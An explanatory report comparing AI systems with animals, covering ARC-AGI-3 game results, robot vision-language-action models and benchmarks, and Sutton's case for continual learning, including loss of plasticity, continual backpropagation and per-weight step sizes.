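Some of these failures probably came from the controls rather than from poor physical understanding. The children could adjust their movement at every moment, while a model had to issue a whole command before it received a single picture of the result. If it turned 180 degrees, it could miss food that lay 90 degrees to its right. Models often lined up almost correctly with a target and rolled just past it. They also had at most 30 replies per task and started each task with no memory of the others, whereas the children could improve over all 40 tasks.

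All three models date from the first half of 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The scores do show that a system could discuss physics fluently and still fail to fetch a ball from behind a wall. Results from current models are needed to tell whether this is still true, and progress on a related kind of test has been extremely fast.

### Games whose rules the player has to discover

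A mouse in an unfamiliar labyrinth receives no instructions and does not know that there is water to find. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts AI systems in a similar position, though without a body. In its turn-based games, the player sees a two-dimensional grid and can act, but nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, the games avoid language and cultural knowledge and rely only on "core knowledge", a basic grasp of things like objects and space that psychologists think people have from early in life.

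The benchmark measures both whether a player succeeds and how much experience it needs. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Any solver that tries everything will use far more actions than the baseline.

In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the record with 30.2%. By the end of November, ARC Prize's results page listed 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models and 100% for GPT-6.2.

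Part of this rise comes from a change in how the models took the test. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest standard results as 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even in the standard set-up, then, the record rose from 30% to 81% in under four months.

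ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned per move. When it could keep its earlier work, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Remembering what had already happened therefore mattered much more than thinking longer about the next move.

GPT-6 Astra, run at the highest setting with its memory intact, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. The model kept notes in its own dense shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through a maze game, then added others to deal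 with guards and moving patrols.

Smaller systems can also do fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran offline on a single graphics card and scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard. It tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It learned about each game only through its input and notes, without changing its weights in response to the test games.

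ARC Prize does not regard these scores as proof of general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true for a mouse avoiding a cat.

### What would count as a fair comparison?

Pak and colleagues require that an animal and a machine be raised in the same surroundings and given the same test before they are compared. If only the test is the same, a difference in scores may come from a difference in experience.

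Their own experiment shows how difficult this is. The agents had the chicks' surroundings but not their bodies, and they moved in simple steps forward, back, left or right. They also started from random weights, whereas a chick starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. LLMs, by contrast, start with an advantage. GPT-6 Astra had never seen the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but it had been trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including many descriptions of games and puzzles. Developers can also train their models on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The people who served as the baseline had decades of experience too, so both players were experienced, and the action counts don't measure how much either needed to learn beforehand.

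Machines and animals can therefore be compared in two sensible ways, which can give opposite answers. To find out which learning method is better, researchers should give both the same experience, as in the chick studies. To find out what a system can do now, they should test each with whatever knowledge and abilities it already has. An LLM may do very well in the second comparison because it can draw on its huge training set, but it would do badly in the first, where its training would be limited to an animal's experience.

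Instructions can also bias the result. The LLMs in Animal-AI received a written guide to the objects in the arena, with tips on how far to move. The children had a two-minute video, and an animal in the equivalent experiment gets no instructions. However, the LLMs had to turn every movement into a written command, while a person can use a joystick.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed publicly about memory. When OpenAI presented its improved GPT-5.6 results, it argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the way to compare companies' models under equal conditions. Both points are reasonable, but OpenAI's is more relevant to a comparison with animals. Nobody would judge a mouse by its performance in a maze if the mouse forgot its reasoning at every junction. For the same reason, it would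 be justified to retest LLMs in Animal-AI with finer controls and a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

These adjustments have a limit, however, because part of what an animal does is control a body with delays, momentum and a narrow field of view. If researchers replace the body with commands that are always carried out perfectly, they test reasoning more cleanly but no longer measure bodily control.

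### Which of the claimed gaps hold up?

Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that game-playing systems could fail badly if someone changed the rules slightly or altered a few pixels. Results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict the broader claim that AI cannot cope with unfamiliar rules, at least for the best models of late 2026 and in simple worlds where nothing changes until the player moves. The ability is far from universal among current models. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static visual puzzles, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

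The claim that machines always need more experience than animals also looks too strong. Vision transformers learned to recognise an object from about as little variety as a chick sees, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to master a new game. Neither result covers everything an animal learns. The transformers only had to learn to see, and GPT-6 Astra had already undergone vast training before it played.

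The chick experiment confirms a gap for agents that must learn to see, move and form preferences at the same time, without outside rewards. But it tested small networks in 2023, so it shows that the problem was hard for those methods but not that it remains unsolved. The evidence on physical common sense is similarly dated. Children clearly outperformed the LLMs of 2024 on the Animal-AI tests, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since gone from single digits to nearly perfect within one summer, and the Animal-AI scores may have risen too.

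The gap in energy use is much clearer. According to Zador and colleagues, training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Using a trained model is expensive too. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost almost $19,000 for the whole set of games, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

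None of these tests measured learning over a lifetime. Pak and colleagues froze their agents before testing them, the LLMs in Animal-AI started each task afresh, and succeeding at one ARC-AGI-3 game does not change a model's weights.

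## Can robots move and handle things as animals do?

Most of those tests did not require controlling a body. Roboticists have spent decades trying to get machines to do this as well as animals do.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could play checkers or do intelligence tests about as well as adults, but nobody could give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

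Moravec explained this by the same evolutionary history that Zador and colleagues later relied on. Seeing and moving are skills so old and refined that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because human brains are not very good at it. A chess player can explain the rules of chess but not how to stay upright on loose gravel, so programmers could write a chess program long before they could program a robot to walk on gravel.

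This explanation fits hand-written programs best. A network can learn a skill from examples without anyone explaining it, but it needs enough examples. The internet holds a vast amount of written reasoning and hardly any record of the forces in a person's fingers. If robots are clumsy mainly because this data is missing, they may improve quickly once someone collects it.

Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* describes another version of the paradox, in which reasoning takes little computation and basic sensorimotor skills take a lot. That version no longer holds up well, since reasoning models are among the most computationally intensive programs.

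### From pictures to movement

The standard robot model today is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It works in a loop:

1. Cameras and joint sensors report what is around the robot and how its body is positioned. A person, or another model, supplies an instruction such as "put the mug on the table".
2. A network that has already learned from images and text combines the pictures with the instruction. This earlier training is why it can recognise a mug that no robot has ever handled.
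3. The last part of the network produces a short series of motor commands, such as a target angle for each joint.
4. The robot carries them out, takes new pictures and starts again.

Many humanoid robots have a separate model for planning (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). In Google DeepMind's (2025) version, the planner can look things up online and estimate its own progress, and it gives the VLA one instruction at a time in ordinary language.

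A general-purpose LLM can also control a robot without a VLA. Jiqizhixin's *Is the OpenAI of Robotics OpenAI Itself?* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes how GPT-6 Astra uses camera images to determine where a robot's hand should go. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles.

A VLA mostly learns by imitation. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records what the robot sees, o, the instruction, l, and the person's command, a. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network π to reduce the average squared difference between its commands and the person's:

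L = average of ‖π(o, l) − a‖²

Errors build up when a robot learns by imitation. A slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position that the demonstrator was never in, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Even if errors were independent, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

### Where the training data run short

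Demonstrations are the most direct source of data, but they take the most work to collect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges explains that an operator performs each task hundreds of times. Robots with only cameras learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter when given more demonstrations, though the designer had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch. But at two minutes each, 300 demonstrations of a single task would take ten hours.

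Simulation is much cheaper. According to Zhidongxi's *Google Serves Up Its Strongest Robot VLA* (2026), another Chinese report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon can build a virtual copy of a real scene from pictures and generate thousands of different practice runs in it. But simulators are less reliable for cloth, liquids and fingertips sliding over a surface than for rigid objects. This helps explain why walking has advanced faster than handling. A simulated robot can fall over millions of times without being damaged, and a simulator can represent stiff legs on firm ground fairly well.

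Trial and error on real robots avoids the errors of simulation, but it is slow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its practice problems. A robot making one attempt a minute would need ten years of non-stop practice to make as many, and someone would have to put the objects back each time. Scoring the attempts is also harder, because judging whether a shirt is properly folded takes another camera and another model.

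### Tasks that robots have practised

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA, on 10 November 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, with movements 20% to 30% faster. Zhidongxi gives some examples:

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
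| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large, but Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, overstates it by advertising "human-level dexterity". The robot fails to fold trousers three times out of five, and few people fail that often.

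The best-known result comes from a trial at Mercedes-Benz, on working production lines in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bins and put them into trays in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model, and that its performance dropped only a little when it moved to the real line.

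Monitor's *Google's AI Sorts Car Parts in Mercedes Factories*, a Slovenian news report, points out that Google has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robots sorted, how fast they worked or how often people had to help. Google also did not publish a comparison with human workers. If the 96% is the success rate for each bracket, a robot filling trays of 20 would complete only 0.96^20 ≈ 44% of them without a mistake.

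### Legs, new bodies and unfamiliar homes

A robot that can walk may still be poor at handling objects. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, could control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips and adapt to a new machine within hours. Yet when picking things up with its whole body, the humanoid succeeded 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and only 45.7% from the floor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, presumably because inserting it requires lining up the thread.

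LLMs cannot yet replace the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Jiqizhixin reports that GPT-6 Astra kept going for five seconds when it tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second. That rate allows 20 milliseconds for each command, far less than an LLM needs. Anthropic likewise found that LLMs mostly fail when they control the joints directly. They can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, which handles balance while the LLM decides where to go. An animal's nervous system has a similar division of labour, so needing a separate controller does not count much against the complete robot.

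There is less evidence about unfamiliar places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence took robots running its π0.5 model into homes that were not in its training data, where they tidied kitchens and bedrooms with some success. The company found that robots performed better in new homes when the training data included more homes. With about 100 homes, the model performed almost as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This is encouraging, but tidying involves a fairly small set of movements, such as picking up a plate and putting it in a sink.

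A robot in a new place also has to understand what it is looking at. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written stories and in simulations where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the stories. In the simulations they often failed to understand their surroundings, and a small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 runs out of 100. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results show that a model can choose the right action in a story and still fail to recognise when that action is needed in a simulation.

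### Learning a new task in a few tries

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) comes closest to the animal experiments. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave LLMs control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as a new melody to play on a toy piano.

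GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 test runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing the toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation run without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no run ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

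Walking across a room was easier than moving laundry, and the piano and the abacus, which require exact movements, were among Astra's best tasks. Limp cloth and awkwardly shaped dishes caused the most trouble. The line between easy and hard tasks was therefore not where Moravec drew it. However, the test was a simulation, and Anthropic's findings suggest that the perfect walking record is better evidence of navigation than of balance.

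Tests on real robot arms show a similar pattern. According to Jiqizhixin, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. According to the same report, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which then completed the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. This is in-context learning applied to movement. For that task, the video replaced hundreds of demonstrations, though a single success could be luck.

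In another simulated test, RoboColiseum, four leading LLMs beat specialised robot models at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but a specialised model beat all four at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum* reports that one LLM recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. Memory mattered here, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

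### How fast are robots improving?

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one rating, on which a lead of d points means that a model's odds of outscoring a rival are

odds = 10^(d/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0, the best model of October 2024, by about 800 points, so its odds of winning a comparison between them are about 100 to 1. A model that is only a little better on every test would also win nearly every comparison, so these odds do not mean that Astra is 100 times as skilful. Another of Playground's figures is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months.

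Most of the latest jump came from two LLMs, which now rank above every model built specifically for robots. Both do much better than expected from their coding scores. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, believes the LLMs' developers trained them for robot use but cannot confirm this from public results.

On the hardest tasks in one benchmark with real robots, the best LLM succeeds one time in ten. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, mostly because of the failures in between. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach nine in ten if the pace since September continued for a year. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would reach about a quarter. Three months is a short period to base a forecast on, and robot forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who in 1983 expected a real market for personal robots within ten years,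 and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020.

### Will more data be enough?

Robot makers mostly agree that they are held back by weak generalisation, meaning that a robot's skills do not carry over well to new objects, places and tasks. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree, the maker of the G1, told the 2026 World Robot Conference that this is the biggest bottleneck. Writing for Google DeepMind, Parada (2026) similarly says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots cannot adapt to unpredictable surroundings and that moving a skill from one body to another is very hard.

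Danijar Hafner, who led work at DeepMind on agents that practise inside a learned model of their world, thinks the method for solving this already exists. In Wenhui Bao's *Will AI's Next Battleground Give Birth to Human Intelligence?* (2026), he says the remaining work is the kind that improved language models: more data, more compute, larger scale and attention to detail. The key and peanut butter examples support this view, as does π0.5's steady improvement as it trained in more homes.

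But language models had the internet to learn from, and robots have nothing comparable. A company would have to pay for most of the data, or collect it by putting many useful robots into homes, which requires robots that already generalise fairly well. The success of LLMs suggests a way around part of this problem, because text and pictures already contain much of what a robot needs to know about mugs, kitchens and instructions. The main thing they lack is the detail of contact, such as how hard to push a puzzle piece and when to stop. That is a smaller gap than a general lack of common sense, and robot data seem well suited to filling it, but no one yet knows whether they can do so at a reasonable cost.

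### The house cat and the teenage driver

LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots and that no machine could do what a house cat does, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports. This still looks right as a claim about all of a cat's abilities together. A cat can jump onto a shelf it has never seen, land safely when it slips, chase something that is trying to escape, and do all this every day without an engineer nearby. No robot in these tests came close to doing all of these things.

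LeCun's claim is weaker if it is about intelligence alone. No cat could match GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Robots' failures with dishwashers and laundry don't put them below cats, because cats can't do those chores either. Robot benchmarks consist mainly of human chores because customers would pay for those. A fair test of LeCun's claim would have robots chase, climb and recover from falls in an unfamiliar house.

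LeCun has also often compared machines with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Car companies have recorded millions of hours of driving, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, though driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. The comparison leaves out what the teenager already knows. By 17, a person has spent about 100,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control a body.

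A fairer comparison for the teenager is a machine that has also learned a great deal beforehand, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which mastered the toy piano in five practice runs. But no model learned to load a dishwasher in five runs, whereas most teenagers who take driving lessons learn to drive. Teenagers also keep improving each time they drive, while the models in Artificial Analysis's test learned nothing more after practice because each test run began from the same saved notes.

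## Would machines that never stop learning close the gap?

A driver learns something from every trip, but an LLM's weights normally stop changing before the public starts using it. Richard Sutton considers this a basic flaw. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs are about "mimicking people" rather than working out what to do.

He takes an animal as his model of learning. Throughout its life, the animal acts, senses what happens next and sometimes feels pleasure or pain. Its knowledge is about this stream of experience, for example that a thin branch bends when the animal steps on it, so it can check what it knows at any moment by comparing what it expected with what happened. An LLM learns from records of what people wrote. When it is in use, it gets no reliable signal of whether a reply was right, and a surprising response from the user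 does not change its weights.

Sutton also says that LLMs have no goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world. This argument is weaker against reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had the goal of reaching the right answer, and a program checked whether it did. Patel raised a similar objection, pointing to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. A system can calculate what follows from axioms, but it has to learn from experience how a motor will wear or how a customer will react. Coding falls in between, since a model can run a program and see what happens, but the results are much more predictable than a customer's reaction. Training on math and coding also ends before release, so Sutton's complaint about frozen weights still applies.

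### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think it is impossible to teach a model everything beforehand and so avoid the problem. They explain why in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally large systems could not hold complete models of each other. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee has to learn one company's habits and one client's tastes, which nobody could have taught in advance.

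*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), describes a small experiment in which a learner benefits from adjusting continually even though the rules never change. A fixed network with 100 hidden units produced the right answers, and a learner with only five had to predict them. Some of the inputs changed slowly. Five units cannot copy 100, so the learner's best option was to fit its current inputs and readjust as they changed.

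Sutton therefore calls it "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic data, which is training data that a program generates. A simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, and Javed adds that human experts have to decide what goes into it. The interviewers objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers at those companies keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent should do this for itself. The need for human experts may be shrinking, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon can already build practice scenes for robots from pictures, but a person or program still has to detect errors in the simulation.

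The big world hypothesis is a good argument that a useful agent must adapt after release, but it doesn't establish that the agent must do so by changing its weights.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but general methods that improve with more compute, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. Go is one of his examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without human games and was stronger than AlphaGo, which had used them.

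Many people cite the essay as a reason to scale LLMs. Sutton thinks LLMs follow its lesson in part, because a simple learning method used enormous amounts of compute to beat the earlier hand-built language systems. But he thinks they also break it, because they learn from human knowledge and the supply of human text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs.

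Patel replied that supporters of LLMs also expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, but want to start from an LLM. Sutton conceded that starting with human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and fall behind.

The Go example is weaker evidence for this than it looks. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, and Sutton points out that we have no such rules for most of the world. Qu's experiments with small LLMs also support Patel's view, because some models learned nothing from trial and error until they had seen worked examples. Sutton told Patel that the lesson describes one 70-year period and might not hold for the next.

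He calls for new ideas mainly because he thinks the old methods break down when learning has to continue. He calls AlphaGo largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an older backgammon program, with an innovation in how it searched. He considers LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, which he estimates is about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

### New training can erase old knowledge

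The simplest way to keep an LLM learning would be to run backpropagation on each conversation. This tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material ruins performance on old material.

A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it predicts

y = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

and both weights are 1, so that it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new example, the input (1, 0), for which the right answer is 3. Because x₂ is 0, backpropagation changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both, but training on the new example alone can't find them.

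The old remedy is rehearsal, or mixing earlier examples into the new training. It dates to a 1987 paper by Hinton and Plaut, according to a 2025 University of Alberta lecture. Rehearsal requires a store of old data and the compute to go through it again. Dohare and colleagues note that, in practice, developers with a lot of new data have usually thrown the old network away and trained a new one on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for an LLM.

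### Networks can lose the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, studied a different problem, which they call loss of plasticity. A network that trains for long enough on changing data may become worse at learning anything new, even if it doesn't have to retain what it learned earlier.

Their main test used ImageNet. They paired its 1,000 categories of photograph to make about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the same convolutional network on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. Between tasks, they kept all the network's weights except those of the two output units. Later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a falling score would mean that the network was learning less well.

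On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy at every step size shown was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. These results are averages over 30 runs, each with a different sequence of tasks.

In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. The network kept training on the old categories, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. They compared it with networks that started from random weights at each stage. Earlier training helped at first, but it began to hurt after 40 categories. At 100, the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

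The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk forward efficiently using PPO, an algorithm that developers have also used to train LLMs on human feedback. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million time steps, the ant did worse after each change. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. A learner's own behaviour changes what it experiences, so its data can shift even when its environment stays the same.

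### What goes wrong inside the network

Three things happened inside the networks as they lost plasticity. One was that units died. The units in most of these experiments output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every example, backpropagation gives its incoming weights a gradient of zero, so they stop changing. The weights of the surviving units also grew larger, which tends to slow learning. Finally, the units' outputs became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of a layer:

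effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ · log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the relative strength of the kth independent pattern in the layer's outputs. Ten equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 10, while one pattern that is much stronger than the rest gives a value near 1. A layer with a low effective rank provides few distinct features for learning a new task.

These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, made it worse without worsening any of the three measures. Researchers are still studying the causes, for example in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

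It's unclear how serious loss of plasticity is for LLMs. Dohare and colleagues estimate that a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as training one network, so they could not run one on LLMs. In a test with shuffled images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some. Adam, the forerunner of the AdamW optimizer used in modern transformers, did especially badly in the same test. About 60% of the network's units died, compared with at most 25% under plain gradient descent.

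### Replacing the least useful units

A new network learns well partly because its weights are small, random and varied. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps restoring a little of that variety. After each ordinary backpropagation update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. If h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights, the score is u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|.
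2. It adds one to every unit's age. Only units older than a set number of updates, 1,000 in the test with 100 image categories, are eligible for replacement.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of eligible units to a counter. With 512 units and a fraction of 0.00001, the counter rises by about 0.005 per update.
4. When the counter passes 1, after about 200 updates, the algorithm picks the eligible unit with the lowest score. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero. Then it subtracts 1 from the counter.

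Because its outgoing weights start at zero, the replacement doesn't immediately affect the network's answers. The zero weights also give it the lowest possible score, so without the age limit the algorithm might replace it again before it had learned anything.

The method scored best on the ImageNet tasks, where its performance held up for 5,000 tasks. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when Dohare and colleagues combined the method with a small penalty on large weights.

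Their results only partly support their conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a random component. On the ImageNet tasks, the penalty on large weights maintained plasticity by itself, with no randomness added. It was not enough on the shuffled digits, and the network that fell behind in the test with 100 categories also had such a penalty. Random replacement therefore seems more dependable, but not always necessary.

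Continual backpropagation also does little to prevent forgetting. The weight of past values in the running score halves about every 69 updates, so a unit that mattered only for a task the network learned last month will score low and may be among the first replaced.

### A separate step size for every weight

Sutton proposes to prevent forgetting by having the network learn how fast each weight should change. A new example would barely change the weights that store settled knowledge, but would greatly change those that track something changeable.

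Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, using a simple prediction problem with 20 inputs. The correct weights for 15 inputs were always 0. The other five were +1 or −1, and one of them flipped sign after every 20 examples. The best learner would leave the 15 alone and quickly adjust the five. Adam keeps a step size for every weight, but it can't do this here because it sets each step size by how large that weight's recent gradients were, and in this problem the gradients are about the same size for all 20 weights.

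IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, looks at the direction of the changes too. Let δ be the right answer minus the prediction. For each weight wᵢ, with input xᵢ, the algorithm keeps a record hᵢ of recent changes and updates the step size αᵢ as follows:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ · δ · xᵢ · hᵢ

αᵢ = e^(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ

The constant θ sets how fast the step sizes change. A weight's step size grows when its latest correction points the same way as the recent ones, because the weight has been moving too slowly. It shrinks when the corrections keep reversing, because the weight has been overshooting or following noise. IDBD learned to hold the 15 constant weights nearly still, and did as well as a learner given the best fixed step sizes from the start.

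The right step size can also change over time. In another test, the learner had to follow a single drifting number through random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the number drifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ at each step, the best step size is:

α* = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

The best step size is about 0.10 for σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.91 for σ = 3. IDBD followed the best value as the drift sped up and slowed down. RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, adjusted its step size in the wrong direction, taking smaller steps when it needed larger ones.

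These are very small problems, and Degris and colleagues acknowledge that going further is difficult. When they changed the size of the correct weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. Somebody would have to retune θ for each new use, which defeats the purpose of an algorithm meant to adapt by itself.

LLMs may also lack the clear division the method depends on, between weights that need to change and weights that don't. In the test, some weights never needed to change, but in a large network the same weight may help store both a permanent fact and a changeable one, like w₁ in the two-weight example. A small step size for that weight would protect the permanent fact but slow learning when the other fact changes.

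### The Alberta Plan and Oak Lab

Continual learning is only the foundation of what Sutton wants to build. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out 12 steps for the following five to ten years. In the early steps, the system learns continually, first with fixed features and then with features it finds itself. The middle steps add prediction, control and planning. The last steps combine everything in complete agents, including one that would enhance the intelligence of a person or another agent.

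The plan does away with separate training and use. An agent would learn at every moment of its life, and it would have four parts:

- Perception, which summarises what has happened so far.
- A policy, which chooses the next action.
- A value function, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimate, and the rise immediately reinforces the move, long before the game is over.
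- A model of the world, which predicts what will follow from an action.

A model that only predicted the next fraction of a second would be useless for planning a journey. The agent needs larger units of thought, and Sutton wants it to invent them. His design for this is the Oak architecture, the 11th step of the plan. A notice from MIT CSAIL, the university's AI laboratory, describes the process in five steps, which a mouse in a labyrinth can illustrate:

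1. Create a new feature, such as "at the water port".
2. Make reaching it a problem to solve.
3. Learn a way of behaving that solves the problem, here a way of running to the port.
4. Learn to predict the result of behaving that way, such as where the mouse will be and how much water it will get.
5. Plan with these predictions, treating the whole run as a single move.

An agent can build new features from the problems it has solved, so its features could become steadily more abstract. It would also keep checking which features help it plan, and replace those that do not.

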